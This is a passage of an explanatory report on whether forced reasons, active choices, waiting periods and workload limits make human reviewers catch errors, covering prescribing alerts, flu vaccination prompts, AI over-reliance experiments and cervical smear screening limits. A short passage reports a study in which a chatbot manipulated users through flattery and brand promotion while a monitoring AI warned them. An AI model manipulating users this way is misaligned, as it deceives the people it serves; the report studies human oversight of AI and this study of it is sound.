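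The intervention most like a required decision was *accountable justification*. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that doesn't call for one, the software prompted her to write a reason and notified her that it would appear in the patient's record. If she left the box empty, "No justification given" would appear instead. If she cancelled the order, neither would appear. The second intervention suggested other treatments, and the third was a monthly email comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers. The researchers randomly assigned each practice one or more of these interventions, or none, and gave every group education on the guidelines.

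Inappropriate prescribing fell in all the groups. With accountable justification it fell by about 7 percentage points more than in the control practices, a statistically significant difference. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, then followed the practices for a year after the remedies ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the share of visits that led to an inappropriate antibiotic, with adjustments for practices that had received several remedies:

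| Group | When the remedies ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The advantage of accountable justification over the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. About four points of this change came from clinicians returning to old habits, and the rest from further improvement in the control practices. Only peer comparison still had a significant effect. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may quickly have noticed the missing prompts, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image.

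Writing a reason seems to have worked only while the software required it. An organisation that reviews AI output can keep the requirement in place, and Linder and colleagues recommend long-term use of such remedies. But the trial doesn't show whether clinicians would still write honest reasons after five years of prompts. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been more willing than most to explain themselves.

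An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested the same three remedies. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% within a year, but the pilot found no significant relationship between any of the remedies and this fall. All the clinicians had completed a training module, and that, or simply taking part in a study, may explain most of the improvement, which also left the prompts little room to have an effect. A practice that introduces required reasons and compares its figures before and after could therefore credit the prompts with an improvement that has other causes.

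Clinicians can also avoid a prompt like this by recording a different diagnosis that justifies the antibiotic. In the pilot, prescribing for all respiratory infections together fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, which is somewhat reassuring because relabelling patients alone would have left the total unchanged.

*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children, agrees with Meeker's result. It found that interventions with accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital tools did.

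### What people write in the box

Most hospitals that ask for reasons do so whenever a doctor overrides a warning, rather than putting the reasons in a prominent note, and the answers are usually poor. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million warnings at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Each time, they had to choose a reason from a menu and could add an explanation in their own words.

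For 43% of the overrides, doctors chose "physician approved override", which records only that a physician overrode the warning. Another 38% were recorded as "no overridden reason selected", which was also an option on the menu. Doctors typed an explanation in only 13,461 of 4.2 million cases, and 68% of these explanations were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh" or a single letter repeated. A few were informative. In one, the doctor explained that a patient was struggling because refills fell due at different times, so the hospital had supplied them all that day.

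An override can be appropriate even when the doctor gives a bad reason for it. Two clinical pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of the main types of warning, although some types are far more common than others. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it gives about 87%, but that estimate depends heavily on 37 warnings about duplicate drugs. Such warnings made up 80% of the total, and many are pointless. A doctor who makes up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths can trigger several of them, and she is probably right to override them even if the only reason she types is "S".

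For warnings about newly recorded drug allergies, however, the pharmacists agreed with only 16 of the 37 overrides they checked. The others may have exposed patients to anything from hives to a life-threatening reaction. An auditor would want to find these cases, but four in five recorded reasons are uninformative, so they can't help her tell a dangerous override from a harmless one.

People don't always write a good reason, even when they know a colleague will read it. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) analysed nearly 292,000 overrides from six medical centres for US military veterans, where pharmacists could use the reasons when they checked prescriptions. The software required a reason for overriding a warning about a critical interaction, yet 53% of the responses were "no reason provided". Pharmacists would have found 43% of the remaining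 reasons useful, which is about one in five of all critical overrides.

A doctor's reason for overriding an alert may be sensible but untrue. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked overrides in primary care against patients' charts. In 121 of them, the doctor had said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed that monitoring in only 43. In the other 78, the doctor may have forgotten, or may have monitored the patient without recording it. Either way, the override looked well justified to anyone who read only the reason.

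Promises of this kind are common. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* compared the menus at several organisations and found many options in which the doctor promises to do something later, such as lower a dose or order a test. Other options had nothing to do with drug interactions, and some passed responsibility to another person who often couldn't see the reason. The study recommends letting the doctor take the promised action from within the warning. Similarly, if a clerk accepts a changed account number because she "will confirm it with the supplier", a company's software could hold the payment until she records the supplier's answer.

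### Accept or decline a flu vaccination

Simple forced choices have produced their most favourable results where the problem is forgetting. Many adults miss a flu vaccination they could have had at a routine appointment because nobody brings it up. In *Using Active Choice Within the Electronic Health Record to Increase Influenza Vaccination*, Patel, Volpp and colleagues (2017) studied a prompt that made staff at one clinic either accept or decline a vaccination order for each eligible patient. Researchers call this an *active choice*. Unlike accountable justification, it requires no explanation, and accepting takes about as much effort as declining.

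*Capsule Commentary on Patel el al., Using Active Choice* (Beckta, 2017) describes a study that recorded vaccination rates at three similar clinics for two winters. In the third winter, one clinic required both the physician and the assistant to choose, while the other two carried on as before. Penn Medicine's *A little nudge may provide a big boost to flu vaccination rates* reports a gain of about six percentage points over the clinics without the prompt, or a 37% relative increase.

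This was an observational study, and its result depended on one clinic. If a new nurse there had been keen on vaccination, her efforts would have looked like an effect of the software. *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* (Kim, Day and colleagues, 2018) makes that explanation less likely because it covered 11 practices and 96,291 patients. At three of the practices, the software prompted medical assistants to ask patients about vaccination at check-in and to prepare an order for the clinician to review. According to Penn Medicine's *Active Choice to Increase Flu Vaccination Throughout the Day*, vaccination rose by about nine percentage points more than at practices without the prompt, or nearly 20% in relative terms.

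The second prompt forced a choice, but it also went to an assistant before the appointment began and left the clinician with a completed order to approve. Part of the gain may have come from dividing the work this way.

Before the prompt, vaccination rates fell during the day, from 44% of patients at 8 a.m. to 32% at 4 p.m. Tired or hurried staff are one possible reason, though afternoon patients may also differ from morning ones. The prompt raised the rate by a similar amount at all hours, so the decline remained. Roughly speaking, a patient at 4 p.m. in a practice with the prompt was still less likely to get the vaccine than a patient at 8 a.m. in a practice without it.

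A forced choice can help with AI output when the danger is that nobody deals with an item. If an AI system flags a suspicious payment and staff leave the flag unopened for a week, requiring them to accept or reject it will at least make them look at it. The vaccination studies provide much less evidence about whether staff would notice that a flag, or a proposed payment, is wrong. Vaccination suits most eligible patients, so a clinician who clicked "accept" for every patient without thinking would have done well in both studies.

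### Why some requirements work and others fail

Both of Strom's alerts were rare, so rarity alone doesn't explain why people heed a prompt. The block produced about 55 alerts a month across the whole trial and the affirmative-response alert about 62, so most clinicians in the first trial cannot have seen one. A rare alert doesn't help much if it appears among many others and takes the same click to dismiss. In Riyadh, the software produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs ordered for patients in hospital, so a doctor who placed 30 orders in a day would have faced almost a hundred. Warnings about the dose of vincristine, a cancer drug, appeared only 17 times in two and a half years, and doctors overrode 16 of them.

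A hospital therefore has to limit the total number of interruptions, especially those that are usually wrong. Meeker's prompt appeared only when the recorded diagnosis didn't justify an antibiotic, so clinicians who saw it usually had no good reason to go ahead. In Riyadh, the clinicians who were interrupted usually had a good reason. When people have to defend decisions that are nearly always right, they soon find a phrase that the software accepts, and they will probably use the same phrase when the decision is wrong.

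The reason also needs a reader who can act on it. A colleague who later opens the patient's record can see that a doctor prescribed an antibiotic for a cold without explaining why. The veterans' pharmacists could read the reasons too, but the software had already accepted "no reason provided". Prescribers would probably have given better reasons if the pharmacists had been able to send orders back. Reviewing reasons takes staff time, so it is practical only if few items need one.

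The easiest way to get past the prompt matters at least as much. In Meeker's trial, clinicians could avoid giving a reason by cancelling the antibiotic, which was usually the right decision. The Riyadh doctors could choose any item on the menu and the prescription would go ahead. With the Home Office's IPIC tool, the easiest option is to accept the tool's output.

Making rejection the easier option is a drawback when the software's proposal is right, as the nearly hard stop was when the patient needed both drugs. Across prescribing research, hard stops did better than soft ones in three of four direct comparisons, but they also caused delays and led some staff to avoid the blocked procedure. How much a delay matters depends on the decision. A company that holds every payment to a new bank account until someone has called the supplier will pay a few honest suppliers a day late, but a patient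 could come to harm within hours if a hospital holds an urgent drug. A block on urgent drugs therefore needs an override that works at night, such as an on-call pharmacist who can release the order, and someone should review every order the block delays.

A more basic problem with applying these trials to the review of AI output is that each one had a preferred answer. The researchers wanted fewer dangerous drug combinations, fewer antibiotics and more vaccinations, and they counted how often people moved in that direction. A reviewer of AI output has to accept the right items and reject the wrong ones. A requirement may only make her reject more of both, without getting any better at telling them apart.

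Such a shift can still be useful, because a required reason for accepting could counteract the low-prevalence effect. But the catch rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong. Without a required reason, she stops 12 of the wrong payments and 10 good ones. With one, she stops 16 wrong payments and 90 good ones. Her catch rate rises from 60% to 80%, but 80 more suppliers are paid late, or 20 for each extra error caught. A company that tests required reasons with seeded errors should also count the correct items its reviewers reject.

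## Experiments that make people wait or decide before accepting AI advice

Unlike the prescribing trials, laboratory experiments with AI advice can measure whether people tell good suggestions from bad ones, because the researchers decide which suggestions are wrong. The usual starting point is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which tested whether cognitive forcing functions stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

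### The meal experiment

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to reduce its carbohydrates. They chose which of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then picked a replacement with a similar flavour from a second list. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates, and explained why. It missed the meal's main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the questions. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate of rice and broccoli and suggest replacing the broccoli. Participants could catch this error by comparing the AI's list with the photograph.

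The researchers compared six versions of the screen:

| Version | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and reasons, immediately |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure |
| Wait | "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, then the suggestion and reasons |
| Decide first | No suggestion until the participant had answered, then a chance to change the answer |
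| On request | No suggestion unless the participant clicked a button to see it |

The forcing designs are "wait", "decide first" and "on request". The 199 people in the analysis came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each answered 26 questions, 13 in one version and 13 in another, and was paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes.

The choice of which ingredient to remove gives the clearest results, because that is where the AI made its mistakes:

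| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI gave a wrong suggestion with an explanation, participants did no better than picking from the list at random. The share who got these questions right more than tripled with forcing, but nearly half still followed the AI, and people with no AI did much better. On the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

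Forcing didn't raise accuracy over all questions, possibly because it made participants less accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. If the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that participants made the right choice after a correct suggestion about 72% of the time with the explanation designs and 67% with the forcing designs. This five-point difference is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises overall accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the suggestions are wrong.

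At the example company, where 2% of payments are wrong, the same figures would mean about four more errors caught and about 49 more good payments mishandled per 1,000 payments. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so participants would have made more right choices by accepting every suggestion. Adding a reviewer makes sense only if the errors she catches matter more than the ones she introduces. That might be true for payments, since paying the wrong supplier usually costs more than paying the right one late.

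Buçinca and colleagues don't give separate figures for the 30-second wait. They found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, but this is weak evidence that the designs work equally well. Each design's result for wrong suggestions is based on an average of about 130 decisions by 44 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between two designs. The experiment shows that the forcing designs as a group reduced over-reliance, but it doesn't show that waiting alone did.

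The experiment probably also left out some of the people a forced delay is meant for. The researchers excluded 49 of the 260 recruits for choosing, on more than 55% of questions, to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. Excluding them is a sensible way to clean online data, but a company's results include the work of its least attentive reviewers.

### Delaying the advice

In the "wait" design, participants saw the meal for 30 seconds before the software showed the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues expected them to form their own answer in that time and then check the suggestion against it.

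A review-time floor normally delays only the approve button, so the meal experiment can't tell a company what such a floor would do.

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) also delayed the advice in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They gave people simple visual recognition tasks and varied how quickly an algorithm responded. When it was slower, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, people said they had often used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

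This supports the idea that people can make good use of a delay when they have something to work on. But judging whether an algorithm is generally good is different from spotting the one wrong payment in fifty, and people who follow a good algorithm more closely may also accept more of its mistakes.

A slow response can also change how people see the AI, whether or not they check its output. *Worth the Wait* (2026) describes research in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and relied on them less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* attributes this to how people interpret effort. They take a slow answer as a sign of effort, which they respect in a person making a difficult prediction. But they think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't rate its answer more highly for the effort.

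With language models, delays can have the opposite effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants took slower replies as evidence that the system had deliberated, although the same model had written all the replies.

The message in the meal experiment, "AI is processing the image", could have raised or lowered participants' trust in the AI. If it lowered their trust, part of the benefit may have come from general suspicion, which is less useful than careful checking because it also makes people reject good suggestions. A company could avoid this problem by telling reviewers that the delay is to give them time to look at the invoice, which is also more honest than pretending that the AI is still working.

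### Delaying the decision

A limited search of research preprints found no field trial of a minimum time before people can approve AI output. Companies may have run such trials without publishing them, and medical or trade journals may contain one. For now, organisations that adopt a minimum review time can't assume that researchers have shown it to work on AI output in ordinary use.

The closest experiment is *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tracked how much each participant trusted the AI on a scale of 0 to 10. When trust rose above 8, participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation before making their final decision. Compared with no intervention, this pause reduced inappropriate reliance on the AI and made final decisions more accurate.

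The same experiment tested a 10-second delay before the advice, with the message "AI is thinking", when trust fell below 5. This did little to reduce inappropriate reliance and didn't improve accuracy. The message was meant to persuade sceptical users to accept good advice, while the pause after the advice was meant to slow down trusting users, so the result doesn't show that a pause works better after the advice than before it.

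The pause in this experiment also depended on the participant's trust, whereas a minimum review time usually applies to every item. A participant whose trust had just passed 8 might notice the pause because it was unusual. A clerk using a system that is right 98% of the time would probably trust it that much nearly all day, so a trigger set at 8 would soon pause every payment.

Research on computer security has produced similar results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with warnings that temporarily block a risky action and draw attention to the information the user needs. People who saw these warnings were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Because the warnings also included a visual cue, the improvement may not be due to the delay.

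In a 2010 online survey on Mechanical Turk, Kapelner and Chandler separated the effect of making people wait from the effect of drawing their attention to the words. In one version, respondents saw a spinning graphic and couldn't click "continue" until a set time had passed. In another, they waited just as long, but the words of the question faded in at 250 words a minute. Both versions improved the quality of the answers somewhat, and the fading text did so more. Since the waiting time was the same, the extra improvement must have come from drawing attention to the words.

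More people also abandoned the survey in both versions, especially the one with fading text. If the least careful respondents left first, the remaining answers would look better even if nobody had read more carefully. An employee can't easily quit a review. Survey questions are also a poor substitute for AI output, because a reviewer has to judge whether the text is right, not just understand it.

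*To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024) found that spending more time with AI advice doesn't necessarily lead to better reliance on it. The study tested changes to a language model's advice on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. One version added a disclaimer about relying on the model, another highlighted uncertain passages, and a third left the answer for readers to work out. People spent much longer on the third version, with the relative time nearly doubling on the estimates. The disclaimer added little time but was still effective.

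Researchers who hire Mechanical Turk workers to label text sometimes set a minimum response time to prevent careless work. In a survey reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers described these minimums as biased and largely ineffective. Workers have a financial reason to object, since many are paid by the task and lose money when they have to wait. But they also know better than most how people get around a timer, and a minimum that suits an average worker will delay a fast and careful one.

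The length of the wait matters too. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) cites earlier work suggesting that people turn their attention elsewhere after about 10 seconds of delay. Participants in the meal experiment had a photograph to study for 30 seconds, but a clerk who has already compared the account numbers has nothing left to do while the button stays locked. A long minimum review time could get her into the habit of looking away from the screen.

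The same paper tests a delay that participants could shorten. They had to hold down a button for up to 20 or 60 seconds to send a request to an AI writing tool, but the wait got shorter the more they had written. The delay was meant to encourage longer prompts, not to catch errors. A company could adapt the idea by unlocking the approve button early for a clerk who opens the scan and types in the last four digits of the account number. Unlike a fixed timer, this would give her a reason to do the check.

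### Questions instead of waiting

Some designs require people to answer a question before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 participants, who reviewed plans an AI had made for writing tasks and the drafts it then produced. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

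The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Combining the two exercises may have been ineffective or even harmful. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chooses a design by asking reviewers which they prefer could easily choose the wrong one.

The result is also relevant to the plans that coding agents present for approval. A user who has asked an agent to delete old files might notice a problem if she has to say which files the plan assumes nobody needs. But writing tasks seldom have a single right answer, and the experiment doesn't show how many dangerous steps in a coding plan users would catch if asked such a question.

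Contrary to Ghosh and colleagues' description, none of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment required people to consider why the AI might be wrong. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for requiring people to argue against the AI's suggestion, which is a different control from a 30-second wait.

In a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of biased AI recommendations. According to a brief summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of the bias.

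The failure doesn't directly contradict the meal experiment. A participant in that experiment could see the missing rice in the photograph. A biased risk assessment may look reasonable in each case and show its bias only across many patients, so thinking harder about one patient may not reveal it. If that explains the result, forcing helps only when the reviewer has evidence at hand that can show the AI is wrong. But the designs may instead have failed to make people think, and the summary doesn't show which explanation is right.

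Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. A separate AI monitored the conversation and, for some participants, displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. One version of the warning only prompted people to reflect, while another required a written response.

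Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations with no warning, 53.7% with the simple warning, and 63.0% with the warning that required a response. Only the simple warning differed significantly from no warning. The two warnings didn't differ significantly from each other, which is unsurprising with about 30 people in each group. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that requiring a response made the warning less effective, but it gives no sign that it helped.

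Some evidence also suggests that better information can reduce over-reliance more than forcing people to think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected short texts. Some saw the AI's suggestion with only part of an explanation, in the hope that they would work out the rest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than showing the complete solution did. They also cite five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

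For the clerk, this suggests putting the account number from the scan beside the proposed one. She can then compare them in a few seconds, and the company doesn't have to make her wait in the hope that she opens the scan.

The recommendation to add friction is therefore too broad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests, among other measures, an extra click or a disclaimer at critical moments. But the extra response in Strom's trial of painkiller alerts made no detectable difference. A question about the plan's assumptions helped in Ghosh's experiment, probably because participants had to look at the plan to answer it.

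### Do people dislike the designs?

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings hardly differed. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system often at 3.78 with the explanation designs and 3.62 with the forcing designs, and their trust in the AI at 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was statistically significant, though participants did find the forcing designs more complex.

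The stronger evidence is a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people who performed better also tended to trust and like the system less. The researchers treat this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptance, but another plausible explanation is that the low ratings came partly from catching errors. Someone who notices that the AI has overlooked the rice has a good reason to trust it less, however long she had to wait.

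Even mild dislike of a control could matter if people can switch it off. An expert interviewed for *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to accept friction more willingly than users of consumer products, who typically abandon systems that demand effort. Yet many developers who use coding agents, who are also professionals, have turned off their permission prompts. Willingness probably depends less on being a professional than on how often the control interrupts and how often it proves useful.

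Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only where they are likely to change the outcome, for example when the AI's confidence in its suggestion is low. This would annoy people less, but it depends on the software detecting when it may be wrong. In the meal experiment, the AI failed to detect an ingredient. If a payment system misreads a blurred digit but reports full confidence, it would skip the pause, so a company should also apply the control to some randomly chosen items.

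### Need for cognition

Psychologists call how much a person enjoys effortful thinking their *need for cognition*. If forcing designs help only people who like to think, they will do least for the reviewers most likely to click through without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured the trait with four questions and split their participants into high and low halves.

| When the AI was wrong | High half: explanation | High half: forcing | Low half: explanation | Low half: forcing |
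|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got the full decision right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

They conclude that forcing benefited the high half more. All three improvements were statistically significant in that half, but only the improvement in removing the right ingredient was significant in the low half. However, they tested each half separately and don't report whether the improvements differed significantly between the halves. The gains in removing the right ingredient were 21 and 17 points, a small difference for groups of this size.

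However, other evidence suggests the same thing. In Vejandla's study, the failure was most pronounced among people with a low need for cognition, and Communications of the ACM mentions a similar result from a larger experiment on scepticism towards ChatGPT's answers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats the trait as especially relevant when software adapts its help to each person. The concern is reasonable, but the meal experiment alone doesn't show how large the gap is.

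The half of participants who were less inclined to think didn't like or trust the forcing designs any less than the explanation designs, whereas the other half did. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter designs for people like them who are less inclined to think. An employer that set staff waiting times by their scores on a personality test would probably face justified objections. It could get more useful information by seeding errors to see directly who misses them and whether a stricter design helps those people.

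### From fifteen minutes to a working day

Most of these experiments used people who had no stake in the answer beyond a small payment. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the results should still generalise, because experts also rely on mental shortcuts when they make critical decisions. Experts do share the problem, but it is less clear that the same remedy would help them. A radiologist who already forms her own opinion of an image before looking at the AI's suggestion would gain little from software that forces her to do so.

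A forced delay may also harm professionals more, because they often know which items deserve time. Spending a fixed 30 seconds on a simple invoice leaves less time for a complicated one, unless the employer reduces the total workload. A 30-second minimum on 400 payments takes up 200 of the clerk's 360 minutes before any further checking.

*Who Does What* notes that forcing designs may have made automation bias worse in some studies, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. The bias could get worse if a design makes people use up their attention on items that are fine, or if people come to believe that the required step has already protected them from mistakes.

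Short experiments can't show what happens after months of use. A participant in the meal experiment faced the 30-second wait at most 13 times, while the clerk would face it 400 times a day. The pause might be a useful reminder on the first morning, but by the end of the week she might spend it checking her phone. Testers in Anthropic's study caught dangerous commands less often after many permission prompts than after a few.

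Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to computer warnings as they were repeated, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance changed. A company might get a similar benefit by varying its questions, asking for the account number on one payment and the tax code on another. No experiment described here tests whether this keeps reviewers checking AI output for months. The best long-term evidence on minimum times comes from medical work that has used them for years, such as reading cervical smears.

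## Minimum times for reading cervical smears and inspecting the colon

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. A laboratory puts the cells on a glass slide, and a specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, called a cytotechnologist, searches them under a microscope for cancer and changes that could lead to it. A slide can hold up to 100,000 cells, and most slides are normal. Laboratories earn more when their staff read faster. For more than thirty years, US law has limited how many slides one person may read in a day.

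Doctors who inspect the colon for growths also follow a time rule, but theirs sets a minimum number of minutes for each patient. Hospitals have tried enforcing it, so colonoscopy is the closest thing to a field test of minimum review times.

### One hundred slides in eight hours

Section 493.1274 of the federal laboratory regulations (eCFR) bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours and requires at least eight hours for a full 100. Someone who reads for four hours may examine 50. Slides from a second job count towards the same total.

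Eight hours is 480 minutes, so the limit implies an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide, but it doesn't guarantee that time for any one slide. A technologist could spend two minutes on each of 90 slides and half an hour on each of the other ten and still comply.

For reading smears, a daily limit is probably better than a minimum time per slide, because it lets the screener spend longer on difficult slides. It also removes much of the incentive to rush, since she can't use the time she saves to read more than 100 slides. But it doesn't ensure that she works at a steady pace. The laboratory has to record only how many slides she examined and how many hours she spent on them, and those totals could be the same whether she kept an even pace or rushed in the morning and slowed down in the afternoon.

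The figure of 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target. A technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, also sets each technologist a personal limit based on her measured performance and reassesses it at least every six months. Although it is an obvious idea, few organisations that review AI output similarly tie the number of items a person may approve to how well that person has been checking them.

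States can be stricter. New York allows 80 cervical slides in an eight-hour day, or six minutes each, though a laboratory director can raise this to 96 for an experienced and accurate technologist. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) includes revisions, proposed in August 2026, that would apparently raise the limit to the federal 100 and abolish the exception. Most laboratories in the state have worked well below both limits. According to Birdsong (2012), 59 of 67 reported rates of 69 or fewer slides a day, and only three exceeded 90.

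### Re-reading the slides called normal

A supervisor has to confirm every cervical slide that a technologist calls abnormal. The federal rule requires a second qualified person to re-read at least 10% of the slides the technologist calls normal before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory chooses these slides at random and must include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

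Re-reading one slide in ten gives patients little protection. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) uses an earlier estimate that re-reading finds only about 30% of the abnormal slides that the first reader missed. If that is right, a missed slide has about a 3% chance of being caught.

The re-reading is more useful for assessing the technologist, but even then it catches few misses. Suppose she reads 70 slides a day for 120 days and calls 90% of them normal. A colleague would re-read about 756 of those. At the miss rates Elsheikh and colleagues found in their laboratory, the colleague would catch about three misses if the technologist had worked at her usual speed and about six if she had hurried, a difference her supervisor couldn't tell from chance.

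The rule also requires the laboratory to re-examine a patient's earlier slides when she is found to have a high-grade lesion (a serious precancerous change) or cancer. It must review any slides from the previous five years that were reported as normal and that it still has. This review helps the laboratory find its most serious misses, though often years after they occurred.

CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes a proposal by Renshaw and Elsheikh to slip known abnormal slides into routine work, a practice that was uncommon in cytology. These seeded errors would let a supervisor collect enough results on each technologist to judge her sensitivity without waiting for real misses.

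### How software doubled the limit

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System. The machine scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, or fields of view, which a technologist examines under a microscope. If all of them are normal, she can report the slide as negative without anyone viewing most of it. If any field looks abnormal, she must examine the whole slide.

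The FDA limited this kind of reading to 200 slides a day. A rival system, FocalPoint, later got a limit of 170, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

Some of the evidence for such high numbers was extrapolated from shorter periods of work. One technologist in the ThinPrep trial read for an average of only 4.5 hours a day, and the trial report scaled that output up to eight hours to get 230 slides. The highest rate, 320 slides a day, was the fastest hourly rate multiplied by eight, but nobody keeps up their fastest pace for eight hours. A company would make the same mistake if it timed its clerks for one hour early in the day and planned the day's volume from the result.

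Laboratories then disagreed about how to count slides. A technologist might review only the selected fields of one slide, read another in full, and do both for a third, and the device labels were hard to interpret. The FDA (2016) reports that it issued a clarification in July 2010. FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* counts a slide as half if only the selected fields are reviewed, one if it is read in full, and one and a half if both are done. The total can't exceed 100. The agency also complained that supervisors were not setting a limit for each technologist as the law required, and it again warned laboratories not to treat the maximum as an expectation.

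The method has an awkward side effect. Let N be the number of slides a technologist examines with the software, and f the share that she goes on to read in full. Each slide counts for 0.5, plus another 1 if she reads it in full, so the limit is

N × (0.5 + f) ≤ 100.

| Share read in full | Most slides allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 25% | 133 |
| 20% | 142 |
| 15% | 153 |
| 3% | 188 |
| None | 200 |

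A technologist under pressure can therefore fit in more slides by reading fewer of them in full. The weights fairly reflect the work involved, but she decides which weight a slide gets, and if she skips the full reading to save time, she may miss a cancer.

### What technologists did when they sped up

Elsheikh and colleagues tested how fast technologists could read slides with the ThinPrep system without losing accuracy. They took three technologists at a laboratory in Indianapolis off all other duties for eight weeks. The technologists worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then spent three weeks going as fast as they felt was safe. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to try to go about 15% faster still, and stressed that this was an expectation, not a quota. Colleagues re-read every slide.

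| | Usual speed | Last two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Misses found on re-reading, as a share of abnormal slides | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The interviews afterwards are the most useful part of the paper for anyone setting a throughput target. The technologists had turned the expectation into a quota for themselves. They stopped looking just outside the selected fields, where they would usually check, and treated as normal subtle changes that would once have prompted a full reading. Two used a timer to keep their pace up. They went through slides so quickly that they sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about it and said they couldn't work at that speed routinely.

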